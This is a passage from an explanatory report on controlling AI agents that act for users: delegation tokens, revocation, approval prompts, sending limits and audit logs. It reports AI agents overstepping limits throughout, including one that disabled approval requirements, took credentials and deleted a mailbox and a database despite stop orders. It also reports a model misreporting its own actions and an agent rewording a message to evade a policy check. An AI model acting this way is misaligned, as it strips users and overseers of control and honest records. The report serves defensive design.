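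OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order, with Astra less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. In one simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, while Sol received 73, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. Socket adds that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

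Both findings can be true. The cases Socket lists from OpenAI's simulation come from fairly ordinary software and office work, whereas AISI tested a model without its usual filters in an attack simulation. Astra may be more careful than Sol most of the time but less careful in that setting. OpenAI wrote in a revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

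A low rate can also include serious failures. In one of the 34 flagged cases, Astra used a service's credential to read Slack messages. In another, it enabled every available action, turned off the requirement to approve each one, and then set up an automated task. An agent that did this with Ana's mailbox would remove the safeguard she relied on, and she would no longer see the messages it sent.

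Some breaches of scope begin with an unclear instruction. According to OpenAI, the prompt in the July 2026 tests listed the networks agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but it didn't specify what they were allowed to do with open internet access. AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. Ana left a similar gap when she mentioned mail but not the residents' chat group. Being good at following instructions doesn't help a model when an instruction is missing, but the model can ask for one.

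### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October 2026 but dropped the plan after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, the model would continue with a task without asking the user for permission and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

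The model also reported its own actions less accurately than its predecessor did. This makes the first problem worse for users. If Ana's agent has posted in the chat group and written to the landlord's other tenants, the summary she asks for may leave those actions out.

Jain described a trade-off that may explain why the problem got worse in a newer model. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished. Suppose Ana's agent has 90 signatures on the last day and every member has had two emails. A lazy agent would have stopped long before, but a persistent one keeps looking for ways to get more signatures, and all the remaining ways are outside her limits. If training rewards a model for finishing tasks and the grader doesn't check how it finished them, the model may learn to exceed such limits, much as an agent that counts only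 signatures may settle on a false appeal.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed it. The company was still looking for the cause when it shelved the model, and planned further training that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The press reports give no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. OpenAI gains some credit for caution by announcing the decision, particularly while it was calling for the industry to slow down. But it also gave up a flagship release shortly before its developer conference, which it probably wouldn't have done if the problem weren't real.

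### How persuasive current systems are

An agent's tendency to escalate is separate from its ability to persuade. Escalation takes a campaign beyond what the user asked for, but it may persuade nobody. MJ Rathbun's attack, for example, didn't get its code into matplotlib. How much a campaign changes what people think or do depends on the agent's ability to persuade, which may be strong even if the agent stays within its scope.

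The best evidence on AI's ability to persuade comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In four experiments with 6,923 people, they compared AI models with human persuaders. In three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with a partner for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the partner was a human or an AI. The researchers measured each effect against a neutral chat about something else.

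| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement they achieved (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary online workers** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **Top tenth of a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Elite competitive debaters** | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, four of them world champions, had strong incentives to try hard. They chose the issues themselves, received pay for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then returned for a second round after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. They still lost to the AI in the same study, although their deficit shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

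The speed and length of the AI's replies seem to explain most of its lead. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

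In a fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. Each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new donation decision. The fading matters less for a petition, because Ana needs the member to agree only long enough to sign.

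Unlike these persuaders, her agent can also read a member's old emails and adapt its appeal to that person. It is unclear how much this would help. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive and another in which personalisation had only a small effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to persuade, so the experiments provide little evidence of what a model would do without that instruction. The models also had almost no room to escalate. They couldn't write to someone else, return the next day or open a second account, and each conversation ended after at most ten exchanges. A very persuasive agent might even have less reason to exceed its limits, since its two permitted emails would bring in more signatures.

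Falsehood is the exception, because a model could make false claims within a single conversation. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Participants mostly failed to notice, and the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether they felt that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). If Ana's agent invents a law, she probably can't count on the members to tell her.

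## Proving who an agent is and for whom it acts

When Ana's agent signs in with her credential, the mail server has no way to distinguish the agent from Ana. Most proposals for fixing this would replace that credential with one that also names the agent. They build on the distinction between impersonation and delegation that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues drew in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules. Under impersonation, the agent's token identifies only Ana to the service that receives it, while under delegation it also identifies the agent and shows that the agent represents her.

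Impersonation in this sense can be limited in scope and harmless. Ana may have agreed to it, and the issuer can restrict the token to one task, one hour or a single use. It still counts as impersonation because the token doesn't identify the agent. By the same test, an agent that uses a delegation token but signs its emails "Ana" isn't impersonating her.

To obtain a new token from an authorization server, the service that issues tokens, an application must submit a token representing Ana. If it submits only that token, the new token names only Ana, and the agent using it impersonates her. For delegation, the application must also submit a token representing the agent, but the server still decides whether the new token will name both.

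### Ana's delegation token, field by field

If Ana's mail provider supported delegation, her token for the petition might contain the fields below. The field names come from RFC 8693 and JSON Web Token, the common token format it builds on.

| Field | Value in Ana's token | What the mail server learns |
|---|---|---|
| **iss** (issuer) | The provider's login service | Who issued the token |
| **sub** (subject) | Ana | Whose authority the agent is using |
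| **act** (actor) | Ana's petition agent | Who is acting now |
| **aud** (audience) | The provider's mail server | Which service should accept the token |
| **scope** | Send mail to the members' list | What the agent may do |
| **exp** (expiry) | Friday, 6 p.m. | When the permission ends |

Without the "act" line, this would be an impersonation token, and the agent could send exactly the same emails.

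The scope field is harder to fill in than it looks in the table. It holds a list of short codes that each service defines. Gmail has no code for "only these 200 addresses", so Ana's provider would have to create one. RFC 8693 also has no field for the number of messages. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* suggests credentials that allow a fixed number of operations. A limit of 400 would cap Ana's whole campaign, but the agent could still send one member 201 emails and the other 199 members one each.

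South and colleagues propose issuing such a token in three steps. First, Ana logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, and receives an ID token, as she would when using that login on any website. She or the agent's supplier then registers the agent with the provider, and the agent receives its own ID token, which can describe its limits. In their medical example, the patient portal could have read in this token that the physician's agent couldn't process video. Finally, Ana signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. Her signature is meant to show that she knowingly granted these rights.

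The agent's own identifier is the least settled part, because people can copy software as often as they like. A fingerprint of a model's weights is the same for every agent running that model, so it identifies the product rather than Ana's particular agent. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that a credential can't prove that only one running copy is using it. Companies have ways of identifying programs on their own computers, but an outside service can't inspect those computers to check the result. Microsoft, Okta and others offer identity systems made for agents, but according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, these systems work together only to a limited extent.

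When the agent sends its first email on Monday, it attaches the delegation token to its request. The mail server checks who issued the token, whether it is meant for this service, whether it has expired and whether its scope covers the recipient. The server can then record both Ana and the agent as responsible for the message.

### Passing rights on and taking them back

Suppose 30 members read Portuguese better than English, and Ana's agent asks a translation agent to write to them. Ana's agent can exchange its own token for one that covers only those 30 members and expires on Thursday evening, and give the new token to the translator. With the original token, the translator could write to all 200 members. The new token still names Ana as the user. Its "act" field names the translator and contains a nested entry that names Ana's first agent.

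Jones and colleagues require services to treat the earlier actors in these nested entries only as information, and to decide on access using just the token's main fields and the current actor. A mail server therefore can't refuse the translator on the ground that Ana's first agent is untrusted.

RFC 8693 allows the new token to be narrower but doesn't require it. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that does require it. An agent can pass on only part of its own authority, and the system treats a request for more as invalid from the start. Each agent signs the token it passes on, and the service checks every link back to the original issuer without relying on earlier checks. South and colleagues also propose that the second agent restate its limits in a structured form for Ana or her agent to approve. That would catch a translator that had misread "the 30 members" as "the members".

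Narrowing each token doesn't by itself limit the total. If Ana's agent may send 400 emails and gives three helpers allowances of 200 each, together the helpers can send 600. To enforce the original limit, the mail server would have to deduct each email from a shared allowance. *AID-Guard* (2026) describes a similar system, which reserves one unit of a quota each time it grants permission for an action.

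On Wednesday the landlord repairs the boiler, and Ana withdraws her permission. Her provider cancels the first agent's token, but the translator's token may remain valid until Thursday evening. Under RFC 8693, an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, and whether cancelling the old one also cancels the new one depends on the implementation. In October 2025, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* called revocation a largely unsolved problem. The problem is worst when an agent can make copies of a token with narrower permissions without contacting the issuer, because the issuer may not know that the copies exist.

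Short token lifetimes limit the damage an agent can do. An agent that sends an email every ten seconds could send 360 more on a token with an hour left, but only six on one with a minute left. One example in RFC 8693 uses a one-minute token. But the agent then has to keep requesting new tokens, and must stop whenever it can't reach the issuer.

*AgentCap* avoids this delay by checking every link for revocation each time an agent uses the token. But if another tenants' group uses the same translator agent, Ana's withdrawal shouldn't end that group's work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that cancels a single link and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another independent authorization remains valid. None of these methods can recall an email that a member has already received.

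### Impersonation and authorization as formal conditions

Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, define impersonation precisely enough to prove a theorem about it. In their framework, each agent has a public identifier and a matching private key, which it uses to sign messages. Suppose agent X presents an identifier v with a signature s. X is impersonating someone if both of these conditions hold:

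- The signature s passes the check for v.
- The identifier v belongs to someone other than X.

One paper proves that an attacker without an agent's private key has only a negligible chance of passing as that agent, assuming that nobody can forge signatures and no two agents share an identifier. This is a standard kind of result in cryptography, but it doesn't cover the case in which Claude Opus 4.6 found and used someone else's GitHub token, because the model already had a working credential and didn't need to forge one.

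The definition also leaves out invented people. An agent that registers ten new identifiers and signs correctly with each one isn't impersonating anyone, since all ten belong to it. Ramil and colleagues treat mass registration as a separate problem and rely on the cost of registering to discourage it, which is hard to reconcile with their assumption that attackers can register identifiers at negligible cost.

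Their definition of authorization is closer to what Ana needs. Agent X may take action p for user u at time t if all of the following are true:

- User u owns agent X.
- User u has delegated action p to X for a period from t₁ to t₂.
- The action falls within that period, so t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂.
- User u has not revoked the delegation by time t.

An email to a listed member on Tuesday meets all four conditions. One sent on Saturday fails the third, and one sent on Thursday, after Ana revokes permission on Wednesday, fails the fourth. In this framework, a revocation takes effect when a shared digital ledger finalises it, which may be some time after Ana submits it. Ramil and colleagues suggest delaying important actions for longer than the ledger takes to finalise a revocation, so that one submitted before the delay begins takes effect before the action goes ahead.

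### Checking permission at the moment of action

An agent can hold a genuine permission that has lapsed or never covered what it is about to do. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about since-fixed faults in three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover the action the agent carried out. In the other five, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it changed, for example when someone rewrote a script that a person had already approved.

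He proposes checking authority at the last point when the service can still stop the action, which for Ana's petition is just before an email leaves the server. The service would need a justification with five parts:

- Ana's approval is still live and covers this exact email.
- The facts it depended on still hold, such as the boiler being broken.
- Any earlier step is complete, such as the treasurer checking the wording.
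- The email about to go out has the recipient and text that she approved.
- Nobody has cancelled the part of the task that produced it.

All five parts have to belong to the same justification. Suppose Ana approves a mailing to Monday's list of members. The list changes on Tuesday, so she approves a mailing to the new list, but then withdraws that second approval. A check that tests each part separately would find an approval still in force (Monday's) and a current list (Tuesday's) and allow the email, even though that approval doesn't cover the current list.

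Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks in which someone's permission, or the facts behind it, changed partway through. The prompt stated the authorization rule, but when the models received no notice of the change, all five mostly finished the task without authority, even where they could have looked it up. A timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by the stronger models (GPT, Fable and Sonnet), but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

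In a further test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed software bugs and tried to publish the results after someone had revoked their permission. An ordinary service accepted all 12 changes, while one with the new check accepted none. In 11 of the 12 cases with the check, the agent then published to a test site, which it had separate permission to use and which its instructions named as a fallback. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

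These results come from one researcher testing his own design, but services could adopt the principle without his software. *AID-Guard* applies a similar principle. It checks authority three times, the last time when the action takes effect, and an action that passes one check must still pass the next. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that the guarantee fails if the policy leaves out a relevant fact or if the agent can act through a service that lacks the check.

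### Websites, payments and proof of personhood

Some agents operate a web browser and click through pages as a person would. Websites that block bots often block these agents too, even when they are doing legitimate work for a user. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, would have agents attach a cryptographic signature to their web requests. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a site could use the signature to identify the platform running the agent, then admit platforms it trusts and restrict unknown ones. The signature doesn't identify the user or list what the user has permitted.

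A site that can identify an agent may still turn it away, as several banks said in October 2026 that they would. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues for a strong presumption that people entitled to use a service can delegate that access to an authenticated agent. One objection is that sites can already forbid customers from lending their access to other people. The paper replies that a friend who borrows access might otherwise have become a paying customer, whereas an agent never would. This is a good answer to a newspaper's concern about lost subscriptions, but it does little to address the risk of fraud at a bank.

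*Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which uses signed records called mandates to show what a user agreed to buy. If Ana tells an agent to buy ten heaters for under $40 each, an "intent mandate" records that instruction. When the agent finds suitable heaters, Ana signs a "cart mandate" for the specific purchase. If she authorises the purchase in advance, the agent may create the cart mandate itself, provided it meets her conditions exactly. Under this protocol, Jason Yeh, whose assistant booked a table he hadn't asked for, could have pointed to an intent mandate that covered only a search.

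In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe the design of a payment system that their company, ChainIT, sells. The system ties approval to a digital fingerprint of the transaction, so changing the payee or the amount invalidates the approval. It also reserves money before each purchase, which prevents two simultaneous purchases from spending the same budget.

An agent could pass all of these checks and still invent a neighbour. A personhood credential is meant to prevent this by showing that a real human is behind an account, without necessarily revealing who. It works only if each person can get only one credential and the site accepts each credential for only one account. South and colleagues suggest linking these credentials to delegation tokens, so that a site reserved for humans could also admit agents acting for verified people.

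If GitHub had required such a credential in July 2026, the agent in the AISI evaluation would have needed a second person's credential to open an account for its fake reviewer. But people could lend or sell their credentials, and a credential wouldn't show that the reviewer had read the code.

| Credential | What it proves | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegation token** | Which agent is acting, for whom and with what rights | A service can't tell the agent from its user |
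| **Signed web request** | Which platform runs the agent | A website can't tell a legitimate agent from other bots |
| **Payment mandate** | What the user agreed to buy | The user and the seller disagree about a purchase |
| **Personhood credential** | That a human stands behind an account | One person or agent poses as many people |

### How far adoption has come

Most deployed agents don't identify themselves as AI to users or third parties by default, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The index covers 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and the browser agent Perplexity Comet.

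The finding relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, because Staufer and colleagues didn't test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They found no information for 227 of the index's 1,350 entries. The gaps were most common in the categories for safety and for dealings with outside systems, and the latter includes identification. Some agents may therefore identify themselves in ways their developers haven't documented, but websites and recipients would find it hard to rely on an undocumented signal.

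Standards for agent identity are also at an early stage. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards provide the "act" field but no consistent way to use it across token formats or to show what type of actor it names. Two companies could both put Ana's agent in that field and still be unable to interpret each other's tokens. His proposal was an individual's first draft from April 2026, due to expire on 1 November, and the IETF had not adopted it as a standard. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) cites another IETF draft, dated 28 August 2026 and also still in progress, on what the internet's architecture needs to support agents.

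*Identity Management for Agentic AI* takes its design for controlling agents' access from a general guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One component intercepts each request and another decides whether to allow it. A company could then add rules for agents in one place without rewriting every application. An OpenID Foundation group is developing a common way for the two components to communicate.

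### The reader never sees the token

A delegation token is addressed to a service, so the mail server can identify Ana's agent as the sender of a message, while the member who receives it still sees only "From: Ana". Critics can fairly say that this leaves the member unable to tell whether Ana or her agent sent it.

The provider could solve the member's problem too, by putting the agent's name in the email's "Sender" field or showing it next to Ana's, as Gmail does with human delegates. The member's mail program would have to display the name, and Ana shouldn't be able to switch it off. This isn't technically difficult once the provider knows which messages come from the agent. A delegation token gives the provider that information, which an impersonation token doesn't, but the provider would still have to add the label.

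### "Do not pressure anyone" is not a permission

Ana wants her agent to write to the members on her list without pressuring anyone. A permission can specify whom the agent may write to, but not that it must avoid pressuring them. *AI Identity* makes the broader point that a credential can't prove that an agent is carrying out its user's intent.

South and colleagues accept that strict permissions suit resources, such as folders and websites, better than open-ended tasks. In their proposal, the user describes the agent's limits in ordinary language, a model translates them into strict rules, and the user reviews the result. They acknowledge that users may miss errors in the translation, and that an attacker could use prompt injection to make the model write more permissive rules than the user wanted. They would keep plain-language instructions as guidance on whatever the rules can't express.

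For Ana, this would mean firm limits on whom the agent contacts, how often and through which channel. Whether the agent made threats, invented laws or attacked the landlord's character would still depend on the model's judgement, unless she approved the text of each email. The objection is correct, but the limits are still useful because they restrict how many people a badly behaved agent can reach. They would have helped less with MJ Rathbun. A token that covered only code contributions would have stopped the agent from publishing its attack on a blog, but its operator wanted it to blog and would presumably have granted that permission too.

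### Agents with their own accounts

MJ Rathbun never used its operator's email address, and the agent in the AISI evaluation opened accounts under invented names. Neither needed a delegation token, so a voluntary scheme would not have affected them. Even an agent that registers may be impossible to trace. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, has used a form of open registration that lets software obtain credentials not linked to an accountable person or company.

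Services could give identified agents more access than anonymous ones, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes as a two-tiered web. This would give honest operators a reason to identify their agents. But a dishonest agent could still claim to be human, so the service would also have to ask its human users for proof that they are human. Fake accounts would then be much harder to open, but the requirement would also burden everyone who now uses the service without proving anything.

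### Privacy and anonymous speech

South and colleagues warn that identity providers could build detailed profiles by tracking agents across services. For example, a tenant might use an agent to ask a law clinic, a tenants' union and a newspaper about her landlord. If the agent identifies itself through the same provider each time, that provider could learn about all three contacts, and the tenant might reasonably decide not to ask because of that risk.

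Identity schemes can reveal less than this. Jones and colleagues tell token issuers to include only necessary data, and allow tokens that represent an anonymous or pseudonymous user. A provider can also give the tenant a different pseudonym at each service, so the services can't easily compare records. Cryptographic methods can let an agent prove a single fact, such as that it has permission to open a file, without revealing whose agent it is. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls these methods promising but says that combining them with existing standards and regulations remains a significant challenge.

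If an agent using a pseudonym defames someone, the victim will want to know who runs it, so somebody must be able to link the pseudonym to a person. The landlord's lawyers or a hostile government could put pressure on whoever holds that link, so no scheme can guarantee both that victims can always find the operator and that nobody else can.

The conflict is smaller if services ask senders to prove only the identity or support they claim. An email sent in Ana's name should carry evidence that she authorized it. An anonymous complaint about the boiler needs no proof of identity because its sender doesn't claim one. A claim that 150 tenants support the repair needs evidence of 150 different tenants, and credentials designed for this purpose could provide it without giving the landlord their names.

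## Approvals, sending limits and action logs

Ana's token may restrict her agent to emailing the members on her list, but it doesn't restrict what the emails say. Other controls apply to the messages themselves. An approval step holds a message until a person approves it, a sending limit caps how many can go out before anyone notices a problem, and an action log records what the agent did.

If the agent is about to promise a member that the association will pay for electric heaters, an approval step means Ana can stop the email. A sending limit would let this email through but could keep the agent from promising heaters to the whole building. With an action log, she could find out which members had received the promise and write to them to withdraw it.

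### How Summer Yue's agent lost its instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue relied on a typed instruction to protect her mailbox. Willison reproduces her message, which asked her OpenClaw agent to suggest what to archive or delete and ended "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on what she called her toy inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered a process called compaction.

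A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of a long task approaches that limit, the agent's software replaces the older part with a shorter version, and the model continues from there. According to Yue, this step removed her instruction to wait for her, but the model still had the task of clearing the inbox.

The agent began moving mail to the trash in bulk. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing, and over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, the last time in capitals, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed every process there, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. ComplexDiscovery's *When the Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agent had deleted more than 200 messages by then. The agent later wrote that it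 had broken her rule and that this wouldn't happen again, but that promise is also just conversation text that the next compaction could remove.

This explanation is Yue's own, though it fits the fact that the same instruction had worked on a small inbox. A model can also violate an instruction it still has. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes an agent that deleted the database of PocketOS, a car-rental software company, in nine seconds. When the founder asked why, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands and said it had violated every principle it had. The rule concerned git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so it may not have covered the database. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but the agent could still quote the rule, so a lost instruction doesn't explain the deletion.

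A check in the software that carries out the model's requests doesn't depend on the model's memory or judgement. With such a check, even if Yue's agent had forgotten her instruction and requested 200 deletions, the software would have queued all 200 for her approval. Killing the process likewise worked regardless of what the model did, whereas the instruction "STOP OPENCLAW" relied on the model to obey it.

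The agent must not be able to switch off the check, the way GPT-6 Astra switched off an approval requirement in one of OpenAI's simulations. It also must not hold Ana's mail token, because it could then send mail without going through the queue.

Checks like this don't slow an agent down much. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Aegis, a program that sits between a model and its tools and allows each request, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while the model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless requests. The result is only weak evidence of how well Aegis would block attacks unlike those in the set.

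### Approving one email and then sending another

Ana's approval should apply only to a specific text and specific recipients. Otherwise the agent could show her a polite reminder, get her approval and send something else. The program can prevent this by tying her approval to a fingerprint of the email, as ChainIT's system does for payments.

It also matters which system records an approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The firm's agent sends a document to a press address after someone confirms in the agent's own chat window. The firm's rule requires a permission from its authorization server that names the recipient and the attachment, and the server has none for this email. Zhao therefore counts the email as a violation, which disproves the firm's claim. The chat window recorded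 a click under someone's account, but that doesn't prove that the person approved sending this document to this address.

### Why people stop reading approval prompts

If Ana spends 30 seconds on each of her agent's 400 emails, approving them all takes three hours and 20 minutes. She will probably start approving emails without reading them long before she finishes.

The best data on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in its manual mode asks before it runs most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced the command shown in one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused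 it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ana would reach 50 prompts with 350 emails still to go.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. In the table below, the figures 800 and 6 come from Anthropic, and the other two are calculated from its totals.

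| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **The tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **The tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode alone stopped 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89.0%. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have stopped only six more, raising the share to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results when it made auto mode the default for many subscribers, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of their own, so Ana may take more care with her neighbours than they did. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more attentive. The test environment also doesn't easily explain the decline over a session.

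People who tire of approval prompts often turn them off, so prompting too often may leave them with no approval step. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts disabled.

### Letting a model approve, and saving people for the exceptions

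A second model doesn't get tired, but it can misjudge what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user intended. The checking model let 17% of them through, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. If Ana had written "deal with the replies", a checker like this might take that as agreement to the heaters.

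The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could lead the checker to a bad decision. If the checker refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review when the stakes are high.

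People seem to pay more attention when the decision is substantial. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Plans may deserve rejection more often, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people read them.

For example, Ana could approve the text of the first appeal and the reminder, along with the list of 200 members. The program would then send any email that matches and hold everything else, such as replies to questions or a message to a new address. If 30 members write back, she has 30 held replies to read, which takes about 15 minutes. Zhao also favours approving a defined batch, because an auditor can still check each email against it.

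Some professionals already divide the work this way. Anthropic's customer story *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding. When the agent reviews another team's code on his behalf, he switches back to manual mode and checks each review himself.

### What a sending limit saves

An agent that sends ten messages a minute and runs unnoticed for three hours sends 1,800 messages (10 × 60 × 3). Ana's permission comes to 400 emails over five days, or 80 a day. If the mail server enforces that as a daily cap, an agent that runs unnoticed for three days can send at most 240.

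The number of messages a misbehaving agent sends before someone steps in is either its sending rate times the delay, or the daily cap times the number of days, whichever is smaller. Without a cap, only quick intervention limits the damage. At ten messages a minute, the agent reaches 240 messages in 24 minutes, and Ana might easily be asleep.

How the server counts the messages also affects the result:

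- If the counter resets at midnight, a 72-hour period can touch four calendar days, and the agent could send 320 emails. A cap on any 24-hour period keeps the total at 240.
- All 240 emails could go to the treasurer. Ana's limit of two per member means that he gets two, and that 240 emails have to be spread over at least 120 people.
- One email can have 200 addresses on it, so the server should count recipients. Otherwise the agent could reach the whole building 80 times a day.

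The mail server or the program that holds the token should keep the count. An agent that keeps its own count in the conversation could lose it in compaction, just as Yue's agent lost her instruction. Limits can also cover actions other than sending, such as deletion. If Yue's mail software had allowed only 20 deletions an hour, she would have lost about a tenth as many messages before she reached her computer.

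Caps also block legitimate mail. If the landlord announces a repair date on Wednesday and 100 members write in with questions, the agent can answer only 80 of them that day and has no emails left for reminders. Ana could give replies their own allowance, but this would also let a misbehaving agent send more emails. It may be better if the server pauses the mailing when the agent reaches the cap and asks Ana whether to continue. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, suggest something similar for agents that suddenly have a large influence, and compare it to a bank suspending an account when it suspects fraud.

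A sending limit can't prevent the first bad message. If Monday's email cites an invented law, 80 members will have read about it by the evening. Ana could set the limit at ten for the first day and raise it after seeing how those ten members respond.

### What belongs in a log entry

Much of the current discussion of agent logs starts from *Visibility into AI Agents*, in which Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs to help outsiders learn where agents operate and who uses them. Both the company that runs an agent and the services the agent uses would keep logs. They presented these measures as options for further study, noted that they would reduce privacy, and left open how much the law should require.

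Researchers and engineers have since worked out what the records should contain. The table shows an entry for the heater promise.

| Field | Entry | What Ana can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Tuesday, 14:05:12 | Whether the agent acted before or after she changed its instructions |
| **Agent** | Ana's petition agent | Which agent to stop |
| **User** | Ana | In whose name it acted |
| **Permission** | Token for mail to the members' list, valid until Friday | Whether the agent had the right to send |
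| **Source of the instruction** | Email from member 52, received at 14:04 | Whether the request came from her or someone else |
| **Action** | Send email, with the text or its fingerprint | What the agent said |
| **Recipients** | Member 52 | Who needs a correction |
| **Approval** | None | Whether anyone saw it first |
| **Result** | Delivered at 14:05:15 | Whether there is still time to stop it |

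*Identity Management for Agentic AI* notes that services often log an agent's request exactly as if the user had made it. A service usually needs a delegation token to fill in both the user and agent fields of a log entry.

The source field helps Ana distinguish an agent that misread her wishes from one that someone else has taken over. It is the hardest field to fill in reliably, because a model reads her instructions and a member's email as one sequence of text. The software can record which messages the model had just read, but Ana can only infer whether one of them caused the action.

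Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a detail missing from all the relevant log entries, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, however many entries there are. According to Zhao, the minimum log fields in a current IETF draft on agent identity include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could list 240 emails without showing whether any went to someone outside Ana's list.

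The log should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewords it, and a person approves the second version. If the log shows only the approved email, an investigator can't tell that the agent reworded it to get past the check.

When one agent passes work to another, each needs to record the handover. A sample log entry in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) identifies both agents, the permissions involved and the earlier task that led to the new one. With such entries, Ana could trace a badly translated email from the translation agent back to her own agent's request.

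### How a chain of hashes exposes a change

A log is poor evidence if someone can edit it without being detected. The usual protection is a hash, a fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the previous entry's hash, which the program also uses to compute the new entry's hash.

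Here are three entries from Ana's log, with invented four-character hashes. Real ones are much longer.

| Entry | What it records | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
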